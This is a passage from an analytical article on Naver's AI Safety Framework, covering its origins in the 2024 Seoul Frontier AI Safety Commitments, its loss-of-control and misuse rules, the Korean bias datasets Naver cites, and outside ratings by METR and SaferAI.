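# Naver's AI Safety Framework, from June 2024 to Version 2.0

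## Naver and the Seoul commitments, up to May 2024

Naver's AI Safety Framework (ASF) is a public document in which the South Korean internet company sets out the dangers it looks for in its AI systems and the steps it takes against them. Naver published the first version on 17 June 2024 and ASF 2.0 in July 2026. Four weeks before publishing the first version, Naver was one of sixteen companies that signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. The commitments included publishing a framework of this kind.

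### HyperCLOVA X and "sovereign AI"

Naver operates South Korea's biggest internet portal, as the Korea Times noted in *Naver founder calls for different AI models to reflect cultural diversity* (2024). It also runs shopping, map, payment and cloud computing services. Its subsidiary Naver Cloud develops HyperCLOVA X, a family of large language models (systems trained on very large amounts of text to generate text). The *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024), by Naver Cloud's HyperCLOVA X Team, describes two sizes, the larger HCX-L and the lighter HCX-S. About a third of the training data is Korean, another third is in other languages, mainly English, and the rest is program code.

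The team also designed its tokenizer, the component that cuts text into the pieces a model processes, around how Korean forms words. In the team's comparison, it split an average Korean document into 676 pieces, against 1,420 for the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4. Korean text therefore takes less computation to process, and more of it fits into the model at once. HCX-L averaged 81.4 on two Korean benchmarks, against 72.0 for GPT-4, but GPT-4 led on two English ones, 62.1 to 53.4.

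Naver offers the models to the public through a chat service, CLOVA X, and to businesses through a development tool, CLOVA Studio. By 2026 Naver listed three model lines on its product page: THINK for reasoning, the openly available SEED, and the lightweight DASH.

Naver calls HyperCLOVA X "sovereign AI". Futurium's *HyperCLOVA X*, a post on a European Commission website, defines sovereign AI as infrastructure and models that let a country or company fully own and control its data. The term also has a cultural meaning. The HyperCLOVA X Team argued that models trained mostly on English text reflect North American norms and handle Korean circumstances poorly. In January 2026, South Korea's science ministry dropped Naver Cloud from its national foundation model project for failing the "sovereignty" requirements, according to Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026). The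 dispute concerned the weights (the learned numbers) of an encoder, a part that converts input into a form the model can use. Digital Today's *Naver Cloud not reviewing second bid for national AI project* reported that Naver's entry had passed the benchmark tests but failed on originality.

### The promises of 21 May 2024

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published account of which severe risks it tests its most capable models for, and what it does when it finds them. The UK government gave two examples of such risks in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, published at the close of the Seoul summit. A model might help someone acquire chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight. Usually, the developer names a risk, decides in advance what test result would make a model too dangerous, runs the tests, and ties the result to an action, such as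 adding safeguards, restricting who may use the model, or stopping. Deciding in advance matters because a company with a finished model has a commercial reason to find its test results acceptable.

A few developers already had such documents. OpenAI, for example, had adopted its Preparedness Framework in 2023. The British and South Korean governments, which co-hosted the summit, obtained the same promise from sixteen companies. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. Cohere came from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Zhipu.ai from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Naver and Samsung Electronics were the only South Korean companies. The British government later added more names, most recently on 7 February 2025, according to the update log on its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments,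 AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

The full text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has three "outcomes" and eight numbered paragraphs. The first outcome, covering paragraphs I to V, is that companies identify, assess and manage risks. Under paragraph I, they assess their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They consider what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and the setting in which people will use it.

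Under Paragraph II, each company sets thresholds at which a severe risk, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and monitors whether a model has passed one or is getting close. The company takes input from trusted parties, including its home government where appropriate, explains how it chose the thresholds, and gives specific examples of situations that would be intolerable. A threshold may be based on a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the deployment context, but it should be possible to check whether a model has breached it.

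Under paragraph III, a company describes how it will keep risk within the thresholds, for instance by changing how a system behaves or by protecting unreleased model weights from theft. Paragraph IV requires a written procedure for when a model reaches a threshold. The company may then continue with the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Paragraph V requires the company to keep investing in all of this work as the science improves.

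The second outcome is accountability. Paragraph VI requires internal governance with assigned roles, responsibilities and enough resources to carry out the first five paragraphs. The third outcome is transparency. Under paragraph VII, companies report publicly on how they implement the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They should still share the withheld detail with trusted parties, such as their home governments, as appropriate. Under paragraph VIII, they explain how outsiders take part in assessing the models, the framework and the company's adherence to it.

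The commitments leave the companies a good deal of discretion. Each one sets its own thresholds and judges whether its models have crossed them. Under Paragraph VIII, companies are to explain how outsiders take part "if at all", so a company could comply by stating that none do. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments in the UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), but added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

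The definition of frontier AI narrows the promises further. They apply only to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", and the text doesn't specify who decides which models those are. It was unclear whether Naver's models qualified, since HCX-L trailed GPT-4 in English on Naver's own figures. Naver nevertheless called HyperCLOVA X a frontier AI model in *NAVER's approach to AI safety*, an August 2024 blog post (Naver, 2024).

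The signatories had to publish their frameworks "by the upcoming AI Summit in France", which took place in February 2025. They may change their approach later if they tell the public what changed and why, a condition relevant to Naver's second version.

Naver made a second promise on 22 May, when it joined the Seoul AI Business Pledge with thirteen other companies. "The World and Japan" Database's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024) covers topics ranging from watermarks for AI-generated content to support for start-ups and fair access to computing power. It commits the companies to internal risk management, but it sets no thresholds and does not commit them to holding back a dangerous model.

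### What Naver already had

Naver's safety policies began with its AI Ethics Principles of 17 February 2021. Naver developed them with the AI Policy Initiative of Seoul National University, its collaborator since 2018. Naver (2021) listed five principles: developing human-centred AI, respecting diversity, balancing explainability with convenience, designing services with safety in mind, and protecting privacy and data security. The safety principle concerns services that might threaten life or cause physical harm.

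Naver started CHEC (Consultation on Human-centered AI's Ethical Considerations) in 2022 to apply the principles. Policy staff discuss a service with its planners and developers, from the first plans until after launch, and suggest improvements. When Naver presented the process at the UN office in Geneva in December 2024, it said CHEC was not a one-sided inspection. This approach probably makes CHEC easier for product teams to accept, but it also makes the process depend on their cooperation.

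Naver has operated a red team, a group that attacks its own company's models to find weaknesses, since the first half of 2021, according to Asia Economy's *Naver HyperCLOVA X Scores Higher in Safety Evaluation Than Other LLMs*. In the HyperCLOVA X Team's account, an annotator picks a topic and a method, such as role-playing or a false premise, and tries the same attack on several versions of the model at once. The annotator scores each response from 0 to 7, and the rankings become training data. If no response earns full marks, the annotator writes a better one, which is also used for training. The conversation then continues from the most harmful response, for up to seven turns.

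The results were decent, but not as good as Asia Economy's headline suggested. The headline was based on a score that multiplies truthfulness by one minus toxicity. Toxicity was very low for all ten models compared, so the ranking mostly reflects how truthfully they answered a set of trick questions. The comparison left out GPT-4. When Naver's red teamers rated answers to hostile prompts in Korean, HCX-S scored 4.21 out of 7, GPT-4 4.23, and the larger HCX-L only 3.82. In a separate test with 305 attack dialogues, 5.93% of attacks succeeded against HCX-S and 7.42% against HCX-L.

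In a reorganisation that took effect on 1 January 2024, Naver created the Future AI Center, a safety research organisation that reports directly to chief executive Choi Soo-yeon, as Asia Economy reported in *Naver Establishes AI Safety Research Organization Directly Under CEO Choi Su-yeon*. Its head was Ha Jung-woo, who already ran Naver Cloud's AI Innovation Center. Ha later told the same newspaper, in *Naver Participates in UN AI Advisory Group Report*, that Naver had judged it necessary to set up AI safety governance systematically across the company. Ha was also advising on a report by the UN's AI advisory body, and Naver had joined the safety working group of MLCommons, an industry and university consortium that builds AI benchmarks.

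The most public exercise was a generative AI red team challenge held on 11 and 12 April 2024 at the COEX convention centre in Seoul. *Gen AI Korea 2024 Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), a listing on the government portal smartcity.go.kr, names the Ministry of Science and ICT as host, and a telecommunications technology association and an AI industry council as organisers. Naver's *Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge 2024* (2024) says the company took part as "principal partner", although Naver later wrote in the ASF that "we held" the event.

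On the first day, participants attacked four Korean models, from Naver, SK Telecom, Upstage and 42Maru. They tried to draw out seven kinds of failure: human rights violations, disinformation, inconsistency, cyberattacks, bias and discrimination, illegal content, and jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's restrictions). Naver put attendance at more than a thousand, while Asia Economy reported about 700 members of the public. The difference may be because Naver counted everyone who came over the two days, including the audience of the second day's conference.

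The participants held about 20,000 conversations with the models. False information accounted for 42% of the attacks, and bias and discrimination came second. Naver did not publish how often the attacks on each model succeeded, so the event is better evidence of what people tried than of how safe HyperCLOVA X was.

Nearly all of this work concerned false, offensive or biased answers, though malicious code and bomb-making instructions came up in April. The commitments called for a level of danger at which Naver would hold back a model, but neither the principles nor CHEC set one.

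### Naver at the summit, and the order of events

Shortly before the summit, Choi hosted Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, at Naver's headquarters. When asked about AI safety, Choi pointed to the 2021 principles and the red team. Naver published the conversation on 20 May and said it expected to publish an "AI Safety Framework". The plan was therefore public before the commitments were signed.

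Naver's founder, Lee Hae-jin, spoke at the leaders' session on 21 May, and Naver reported the speech in a press release the next day. Lee said that a search engine offers a list of results to choose from, while an AI model usually gives one answer. Lee argued that having fewer options is a safety issue because it matters most for children and teenagers. Lee also argued that if a few models came to dominate, people's view of history and culture would narrow to the answers those models gave. Lee called for many models from many regions, and Naver offered to help other countries build their own.

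This has little to do with biological weapons or loss of human oversight, and it suits a product that Naver wanted to sell abroad. Naver did not mention the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in the release. The British government's announcement included comments from thirteen of the sixteen signatories, but none from Naver. Lee did tell the summit that Naver would unveil its AI Safety Framework "next month".

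At the 2024 Seoul summit, Naver gave only the ASF's name and an approximate publication date. Some later reporting has merged the summit with the release. In *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework* (2026), for example, Lee So-Hyun of the business daily Edaily wrote that Naver had unveiled the ASF at the summit. The cover of the ASF gives 17 June 2024 as the initial publication date (Naver, 2024). Naver has evidently edited the document since, because the current cover also names a unit created only in 2026, but the press release announcing the framework carries the same June date. Naver therefore published the ASF nearly eight months before the deadline in France.

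## The framework of June 2024

The first version of the ASF is nine pages long in the PDF that Naver now hosts. Naver names two dangers, loss of control and misuse, and sets out a timetable of assessments for the first and a table of deployment rules for the second. Brief passages on governance and outside partners follow. Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework... Targeting Global Market with Safe AI* described the ASF as the first attempt of its kind in South Korea.

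### Copies of the text

Naver announced the ASF on Channel Tech, its technology channel, and published an English version as a blog post on 7 August (Naver, 2024). The Korean and English PDFs now on the company's website are edited copies. Their covers list the AI Safety Center as manager, which dates from March 2026 according to Naver (2026).

Both PDFs also have a closing section, "Looking Ahead", which the August 2024 post lacks. In it, Naver says it plans to develop "safe sovereign AI" with other countries, incorporate the ASF into its CHEC consultations, and make its governance more concrete. It also plans to cooperate with organizations such as the OECD and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers.

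This part is probably a late translation of older Korean text. One page of the English PDF still has a Korean header, and Naver had already mentioned the plans for sovereign AI and culture-specific benchmarks in its press release of 17 June 2024. The other plans may not all date from 2024. The differences between the English copies matter less than those between English and Korean, because the rest of the English text, including the risk definitions and the rules, is the same in the post and the PDF.

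### The two risks

Naver's English text defines loss of control as "AI systems causing severe disempowerment of the human species". The Korean definition is a little more concrete, describing a grave risk that people will be unable to influence AI systems in the future. Naver excludes today's automation in both languages. It does not describe how people might lose control, for instance through a model that copies itself to other computers or deceives its testers.

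In the Korean text, but not the English, Naver also writes that loss-of-control risk does not rise continuously as performance improves, although some people think it could appear once systems become advanced enough. Naver presents its monitoring as a response to that public concern. In the English text, Naver writes that it takes the risk seriously and looks "for signs of alarm", and that its assessments examine whether risk and capability are "positively correlated". The English text could easily make Naver seem more worried than the Korean text does.

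In the English text, misuse means using AI systems to develop "hazardous biochemical weapons" or otherwise using them against their original purpose. The Korean text instead gives the example of developing biochemical substances, which includes legitimate work. In the same version, Naver says that misuse risk exists regardless of how technically advanced a system is. This helps explain why, in the ASF, the loss-of-control rules depend on a system's capability and the misuse rules on its purpose. Naver's claim is doubtful for weapons, though, since a model that gets the chemistry wrong is not much use to an attacker.

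Naver also mentions the technological limitations of AI as a concern, but provides no separate tool for them. Its blog post of 19 August 2024 lists these limitations as a separate risk type, covering hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), hate speech, biased data and copyright. The post gives disinformation and scams as examples of misuse, and people leaving too many decisions to AI as one of its examples of loss of control. These problems are milder and more familiar than those in the ASF, so it seems Naver had not settled on one meaning for "misuse" or for "loss of control".

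### The AI Risk Assessment Scale

The AI Risk Assessment Scale is Naver's rule for when to assess a system for loss-of-control risk. It has three classes: hyperscale, frontier and future AI. Frontier AI has the highest capabilities that exist now or will exist soon. The other two definitions say little more than the names, since hyperscale AI means "hyper-scale AI systems" and future AI means "AI systems of the future".

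Naver intends to assess frontier AI every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold. It will choose a schedule for future AI once the capabilities are clearer. The English table lists the assessment cycle for hyperscale AI as "non-existent", while the Korean table of assessment cycles omits the class.

The label therefore determines whether HyperCLOVA X is assessed at all. Naver applied both labels to it in one sentence of its August post, calling it a frontier model and the third hyper-scale generative AI model in the world. *AI for people*, a Futurium text about a Naver telephone service, had already called it "a frontier AI" in the year HyperCLOVA X appeared. By Naver's own description, the quarterly schedule applied to HyperCLOVA X, though Naver words the schedule as a goal in both Korean and English.

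The sixfold trigger adds very little to this schedule. Naver accepts training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a rough indicator of capability, because performance usually rises with size. Assume that Naver's training compute grows steadily at fourfold a year (an assumption for the sake of the example, not a figure from Naver). The time it takes to grow sixfold is then:

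ln 6 / ln 4 ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15.5 months.

Naver would have completed five quarterly assessments by then, with compute growing only about 1.4-fold between assessments. The trigger would prompt an assessment before the quarterly rule only if compute rose sixfold within three months, which is 6⁴, or 1,296-fold, a year. At any realistic steady rate of growth, the quarterly assessment would come first.

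Compute rises in jumps, when a company finishes a new model. If Naver completed a model with six times the compute of its predecessor a week after a quarterly assessment, the trigger would bring the next assessment forward by almost three months. But this depends on the baseline, which Naver does not define. The Korean wording refers only to capability having grown sixfold compared with before, and "before" could mean the last assessment, the previous model or some fixed starting point.

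Both numbers also appear in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published a month before the ASF. Google aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in "effective compute" and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Effective compute also counts progress in data and algorithms, and Google estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model roughly 2 to 2.5 times as large. The compute interval is for more powerful models, and the three-month interval is for updates to a model Google already has. Naver does not mention Google, but it probably borrowed the numbers. It applied both to the performance of a system in general, so one of them is nearly redundant. If Naver measures performance by raw training compute, it will also miss improvements from better data or training methods.

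Google's intervals were part of a larger procedure. Google first described "critical capability levels" at which a model could become dangerous without safeguards, such as being able to significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats. It then planned tests with a defined pass condition, which a model should meet at least one interval before reaching the dangerous level. If a model passed, Google would prepare a response plan, and it would pause deployment or development if the safeguards weren't ready.

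Naver's framework sets a timetable for assessments but does not name the tests, the result that would count as alarming, or what would happen after such a result. Naver could carry out the assessment every quarter and have nothing to compare the findings with. The Seoul commitments, by contrast, called for thresholds that people could check. The first version of Google's framework was also incomplete. It left the danger of AI systems acting against humans to future work, whereas Naver made loss of control one of its two main risks.

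### The AI Risk Assessment Matrix

For misuse, Naver asks whether a system has a general or a special purpose, and how much it needs guardrails, meaning technical or policy measures that limit what the system will do or who may use it. The answers lead to one of four rules:

| | Low need for guardrails | High need for guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| **General purpose** | Deploy, then monitor | Withhold until Naver has added safety measures |
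| **Special purpose** | Open to authorised users only | Do not deploy |

A model that Naver built to help biochemists develop new substances would have a special purpose, so Naver would never release it to the general public. If the need for guardrails were low, Naver would give qualified users access. Naver used much the same example in its press release. If the model could also design a working weapon and nothing reliably prevented this, the need for guardrails would be high and Naver would not deploy it.

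A general chatbot such as CLOVA X starts in the upper row. If the need for guardrails is low, Naver releases it and continues to monitor it. If testers got it to explain how to make a nerve agent, Naver would withhold it, add guardrails such as a safety update to the underlying model, and release it only once the risk had fallen far enough. Naver also wants the "special-use capabilities" of general systems blocked, so the chatbot should refuse to do what the biochemistry model does for its authorised users.

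Low is hard to tell from high. In English, Naver promises to "calculate the probability of risks" with the help of different teams, while in Korean it promises only to assess whether a risk could occur. It gives no cut-off in either language. The rows are easier to apply, but they depend on the model's intended purpose rather than its capabilities. A chatbot that is excellent at biochemistry still counts as general, so the outcome depends entirely on its guardrails.

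The "do not deploy" cell is the strictest rule in the ASF, and Naver's explanations of it conflict. In the ASF, Naver writes that a special-purpose system with a high need for guardrails could exist "in theory" but should not be deployed. In the press release, Naver writes that it withholds any system needing extensive safety measures, "regardless of their intended use", until further measures have reduced the risk. On that reading, the ban lasts only until the guardrails work, when the system moves to the left-hand column and authorised users get access to it.

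Naver more likely intended the temporary reading, which matches its general instruction elsewhere in the ASF to delay deployment until risks have fallen. Under that reading, the cell is less strict than it looks, because "do not deploy" differs from "withhold" only in who eventually gets access.

All four rules concern deployment. Naver sets no condition under which it would stop developing a model, although the Seoul commitments also covered development. The framework has no rule for protecting model weights from theft, whereas Google listed several levels of such protection. It also has no separate rule for weights that anyone may download, such as those of Naver's later SEED models. Google warned that releasing weights may allow others to remove the safeguards, and Naver wrote in August 2024 that open-source release makes monitoring difficult.

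### Who decides

The ASF has three levels of governance. At the working level, the Future AI Center brings together different teams to discuss the risks of AI systems. A risk management working group then decides which issues should go to the board. The board, or its risk management committee, makes the final decision.

Taking the most serious questions to the board is sensible, because directors have less reason than a product team to protect a launch date. But the board depends on what the working group passes on, and Naver gives no criteria for that choice. It also does not say who carries out the quarterly assessment, how quickly a warning must reach the board, or who may halt a launch in the meantime, and it gives outsiders no role in the decision.

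When Naver created the Future AI Center, Asia Economy reported that the centre was responsible for both advancing AI technology and making it safer, and that its head, Ha Jung-woo, oversaw AI strategy with a team of about 100. The centre therefore had a stake in the systems whose risks it discussed.

The structure was also less complete than the English text suggests. Naver lists what its governance "includes" in the English version, but writes in the Korean version that it is still putting the management structure in place.

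### What the Korean datasets measure

Naver cites three datasets from its research, SQuARe, KoSBi and KoBBQ, as evidence that it already uses guardrails, and states that it applies these datasets to HyperCLOVA X. It doesn't explain in the ASF whether it uses them for training, testing or both.

SQuARe (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2023) contains about 49,000 sensitive questions in Korean, with 42,000 acceptable and 46,000 unacceptable answers. HyperCLOVA, the predecessor of HyperCLOVA X, wrote the questions and answers from South Korean news headlines and petitions, and crowd workers labelled them. The questions ask for an opinion on a divisive issue, a judgement where a clear ethical norm applies, or a prediction, such as "Should you invest in Samsung?" An acceptable answer causes no harm but still addresses the question, for example by pointing out that share prices are hard to foresee.

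The team, which included Ha, then trained a classifier on the data to recognise acceptable answers. HyperCLOVA wrote eight answers to each question, and the classifier picked the best. According to human raters, this reduced the share of unacceptable answers from 45.1% to 20.8%. For OpenAI's GPT-3, the share fell from 22.4% to 7.8%. However, the crowd workers who labelled the dataset often disagreed about what was acceptable. The experiment also used the 2021 version of HyperCLOVA, so the results support the method but do not show whether HyperCLOVA X is safe.

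KoSBi and KoBBQ are about social bias. *KoBBQ* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes KoSBi as testing whether a model's output is safe towards social groups in a Korean setting, and as dividing unsafe output into stereotypes, prejudice and discrimination.

KoBBQ is a multiple-choice test that Jin and colleagues adapted from an American one. A typical item describes a grandparent and a grandchild trying to book a taxi by phone outside a supermarket, and asks who was not comfortable using the phone. The short version doesn't include this information, so the right answer is "unknown". A longer version adds the missing fact, which sometimes fits the stereotype and sometimes contradicts it. A model shows bias when it picks the stereotyped answer without evidence, or when it answers less accurately because the facts contradict the stereotype.

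The American test needed more than translation because some stereotypes are different in South Korea. The test links drug use with poor people, for example, while the Korean stereotype links it with rich people. Jin and colleagues removed items that didn't fit South Korea, changed the groups in others, and added four categories, including region of origin and educational background. For each stereotype, they asked 100 South Koreans whether it existed and which group it was about. The final set has 76,048 samples in 12 categories.

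The three datasets address what Naver calls technological limitations. None of them measures either of the risks defined in the ASF, which are that a model could help someone make a weapon and that people could lose control of it. Lee and colleagues set their work apart from research on ill-intentioned users because they wanted to know how a model treats people who ask in good faith. Most of the red-team testing that Naver described in August 2024 also addressed technological limitations. It covered 14 areas, and the five that Naver named were hate speech, violence, biased information, factual inaccuracies and copyright infringement.

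### Naver's case for culturally specific safety

Naver included this research because it regards safety as partly local. In "Looking Ahead", it writes that building a Korean-centred model taught it that "cultural and geopolitical circumstances and local perspectives" can affect both performance and safety. On this view, a developer should train and evaluate a model on data from the society that will use it. For other countries, Naver proposes to identify each culture's AI needs and the associated risks, improve the benchmarks for those risks, and distribute suitable tools. Chief executive Choi Soo-yeon made the same argument in the press release and described the goal as an AI ecosystem in which regional cultures and values "coexist securely".

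KoBBQ supports the part of the argument about testing. When the question left the answer open, models generally showed more bias on KoBBQ than on a machine translation of the American test, so a developer who relied on the translation would have underestimated their bias. On the items that needed no change of social group, for instance, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a bias score of 0.18 on KoBBQ and 0.12 on the machine translation.

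The benchmark results give less support to the idea that a model built in Korea is safer for Koreans. In tests in August and September 2023, Jin and colleagues found that CLOVA X correctly answered "unknown" in 86.0% of the open cases, against 96.5% for GPT-4. When the text did contain the answer, CLOVA X found it 77.5% of the time and GPT-4 95.9%. CLOVA X also had the higher bias score in both settings, although GPT-4's few mistakes in the open cases leaned more consistently towards the stereotype. The tests used an early version of CLOVA X, but Naver's own lab helped to build the benchmark.

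Naver does not explain how the argument applies to loss of control or biochemical weapons, where the harm would be much the same in any culture. Language could still matter. For example, a model might refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Korean, and a Korean developer would be well placed to notice. Naver does not make that case in the ASF, and none of the three datasets tests for it.

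## Evidence of use and outside assessments, 2024 to 2026

### The Seoul commitments, one by one

Naver met the deadline, publishing the ASF nearly eight months before the Paris summit. By December 2025, twenty companies had signed the commitments and twelve had published a policy, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Naver is the only South Korean company on METR's list of twelve, which does not include Samsung Electronics. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names six companies that had not kept the promise, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

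Naver got little credit for the ASF at first. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (September 2024), Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung counted only four companies with a framework and 13 others that had promised one in Seoul but not yet published it. The 16 companies that signed in Seoul included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which already had frameworks, so Naver must have been among the 13. The team may have missed the ASF, which Naver didn't publish in English until that August, or decided that it didn't fit their definition of a framework.

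The content of the ASF meets the commitments much less well:

| Commitment | Result | What decides it in the ASF |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks before deployment and across the lifecycle | Partly met | Naver promises assessment "at all stages", but schedules loss-of-control checks by the calendar |
| II. Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Not addressed | "High risk" leads to "Do not deploy", but Naver does not define "high" |
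| III. Explain the safeguards | Partly met | Access limits and model updates, but no protection of model weights |
| IV. Set a procedure for reaching a threshold | Partly met | Naver delays deployment until it has reduced the risk, but sets no rule for stopping development |
| V. Keep investing in this work | Partly met | Naver promises updates and monitoring, but the research it cites concerns bias and sensitive questions |
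| VI. Assign roles and resources | Partly met | Three levels of governance, but no mention of resources |
| VII. Report publicly on implementation | Not addressed | No promise to publish assessments or share them with the government |
| VIII. Explain the role of outsiders | Partly met | Universities, users and red-team participants help with research and testing, but nobody outside checks the framework or Naver's adherence to it |

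Naver comes closest on paragraph VI, because it names the bodies involved and gives the board the final decision.

Naver's framework leaves a gap under paragraph I of the commitments, which calls for an assessment before deployment. Naver assesses the risk of misuse before it deploys a system, but it assesses the risk of loss of control quarterly. If it finished a loss-of-control assessment on 1 March and launched a new model on 10 March, the next assessment might not take place until June, unless the new model's performance had risen sixfold.

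The signatories also affirmed a list of current best practices, which AGORA reproduces with the commitments. One is to help users recognise AI-generated images and sound. Naver made progress on this in July 2024 by joining the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which develops standards for AI watermarks, according to its December press release (Naver, 2024). Another is internal and external red-teaming for "severe and novel threats". Outsiders took part in the public challenge of April 2024, but their most common attacks concerned false information and bias.

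### Whether a trailing developer needs thresholds

The lack of thresholds is the most serious gap, because paragraphs III, IV and V depend on them and Naver can't keep a risk below a limit it hasn't set.

A defender of Naver could answer that a short framework is proportionate for now. The commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. If stronger models are already on the market, a weaker Korean one adds little danger, and Naver would waste effort writing a long list of thresholds for abilities its model doesn't have.

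The evidence on Naver's models supports the first part of this. HCX-L already trailed GPT-4 in English in 2024. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), Naver Cloud's technical report on a reasoning model with openly available weights, compares the model with others of similar size. It reports strong results in Korean and on agent tasks, in which a model uses tools to complete a job in several steps, but does not present the model as a rival to the largest systems.

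The amount of computation points the same way. The team trained the model on 6 trillion tokens (pieces of text) in the first of four stages. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and the model's name gives its size as 32 billion parameters:

6 × 32 billion × 6 trillion ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

Microsoft's framework, which Stelling and colleagues quote, requires an initial check of any model pre-trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, almost 90 times the figure for Naver's model. Later training stages add to Naver's total, but they would have to add an enormous amount to close that gap. The model is clearly far below the scale at which Microsoft's compute rule applies, though compute is an imperfect guide to ability and Naver may have stronger unreleased models.

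Naver called HyperCLOVA X a frontier model in August 2024. If it was one in the sense of the commitments, they required Naver to publish thresholds for it. If it wasn't, the ASF's most specific promise, quarterly assessments, may not apply to it either, because Naver reserves them for frontier AI. This makes it hard to defend the ASF by arguing that Naver's models are not at the frontier.

Two other companies found low-effort ways to set thresholds for models behind the frontier, as METR shows with excerpts from their policies. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, chose a score of 50% on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. If its models pass that score before Magic has adequate tests for dangerous capabilities, it will halt further development until the tests are ready. If G42's model does worse on the relevant benchmarks than another company's model that is definitely below a danger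 threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below it too.

Naver could have adopted either rule in a few sentences. It can reasonably run fewer tests because it is behind the leaders, but that doesn't justify leaving out the point at which it would need to run more.

### METR's nine elements

In December 2025, METR compared the twelve policies, without grading them, by looking for nine common elements and quoting the passages where it found them. It found five in the ASF: safeguards on deployment, conditions for halting deployment, a schedule for evaluations, accountability, and a promise to update the policy. It did not find capability thresholds, security for model weights, conditions for halting development, or capability elicitation, which means trying to bring out everything a model can do, for instance by training a test copy not to refuse requests.

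Six companies have all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. NVIDIA has five, like Naver, and Cohere has four.

METR's result of five out of nine is fairly generous to Naver. METR quotes the same passage as evidence for both deployment safeguards and halting deployment. For updates, it quotes one sentence in which Naver says it will keep the framework current, without giving a date or procedure, whereas OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise a review at least once a year.

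Naver is the only one of the twelve companies without any measures to secure model weights. The case that this is proportionate to the risk is quite strong. A stolen model does less harm if thieves could download an equally capable one for free, and Naver gives away the weights of some of its own models, including HyperCLOVA X 32B Think.

But METR notes that deployment safeguards work only while the developer has secure possession of the weights. Before releasing a model's weights, Naver would therefore need to know what the model can do without its safeguards. This requires elicitation, which the ASF also lacks.

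### SaferAI's score of 10%

Stelling and colleagues carried out the most detailed outside assessment while working at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. They scored the same twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: how a company identifies risks, how it decides what level of risk is acceptable, what it does to reduce risk, and who is responsible. Two researchers initially scored the frameworks, and two others reviewed the scores.

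Naver came eleventh:

| | Naver | Highest | Lowest | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall** | 10% | Anthropic, 34% | Cohere, 8% | 18% |
| **Risk identification** | 7% | OpenAI, 32% | Naver, Microsoft and Cohere, 7% | 16% |
| **Risk analysis and evaluation** | 7% | OpenAI, 28% | Cohere, 5% | 17% |
| **Risk treatment** | 8% | Anthropic, 41% | xAI, 5% | 21% |
| **Risk governance** | 18% | Anthropic, 49% | Cohere, 7% | 20% |

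Stelling and colleagues give four main reasons for Naver's low score. Naver has no risk indicators, meaning measurable signs that a model is becoming dangerous. It doesn't explain why it chose its two risks over others. It doesn't trace step by step how a model could lead to harm. It mentions only a few safeguards and doesn't connect them to particular risks. This last criticism is a little harsh, since the AI Risk Assessment Matrix does assign rules to misuse, but Naver names no safeguard for loss of control. Naver also scored zero for internal audit, incident procedures, and sharing evaluation results.

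Naver earned about a third of its total from two passages. It scored 90% for the role of its board, tied with OpenAI for the highest score. That criterion carries 2.5% of the weight, so it contributed about 2.3 of Naver's 10 points. Naver also scored 90% for how often it assesses its models, second only to Anthropic, and this score added another 1.1 points.

Both marks look too high, because the board sees only what the working group sends it and the sixfold trigger would rarely bring an assessment forward. But Stelling and colleagues say they score whether a commitment is present, not whether it is well designed. They also lowered Google DeepMind's score because the company had replaced its fixed testing intervals with "regular" evaluations. Naver had probably borrowed its numbers from Google DeepMind, but it kept them after Google DeepMind dropped its own.

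A score of 10% is better than it sounds, because the scale measures young companies' policies against industries with decades of practice. Even a company that copied the best available commitment on every criterion would reach only 54%. The team also scored only the frameworks, so a company with careful internal procedures but a short public document would score badly. Other methods rank companies differently. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while the scorecard AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

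Even so, Naver scored well below the median of the companies rated on the same scale, and its distance from the frontier only partly explains this. Magic scored 11% and Cohere 8%, so smaller developers may tend to write less substantial frameworks. But G42 came third with 24%. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which probably made it easier to score well on SaferAI's criteria, but G42's result still shows that a company outside the leading group can publish a more substantial framework.

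Stelling and colleagues also give a reason to be wary of the proportionality argument in general. If every company judges its risks against what its competitors already do, standards could fall across the industry without any one company appearing reckless.

### Looking for the quarterly assessments

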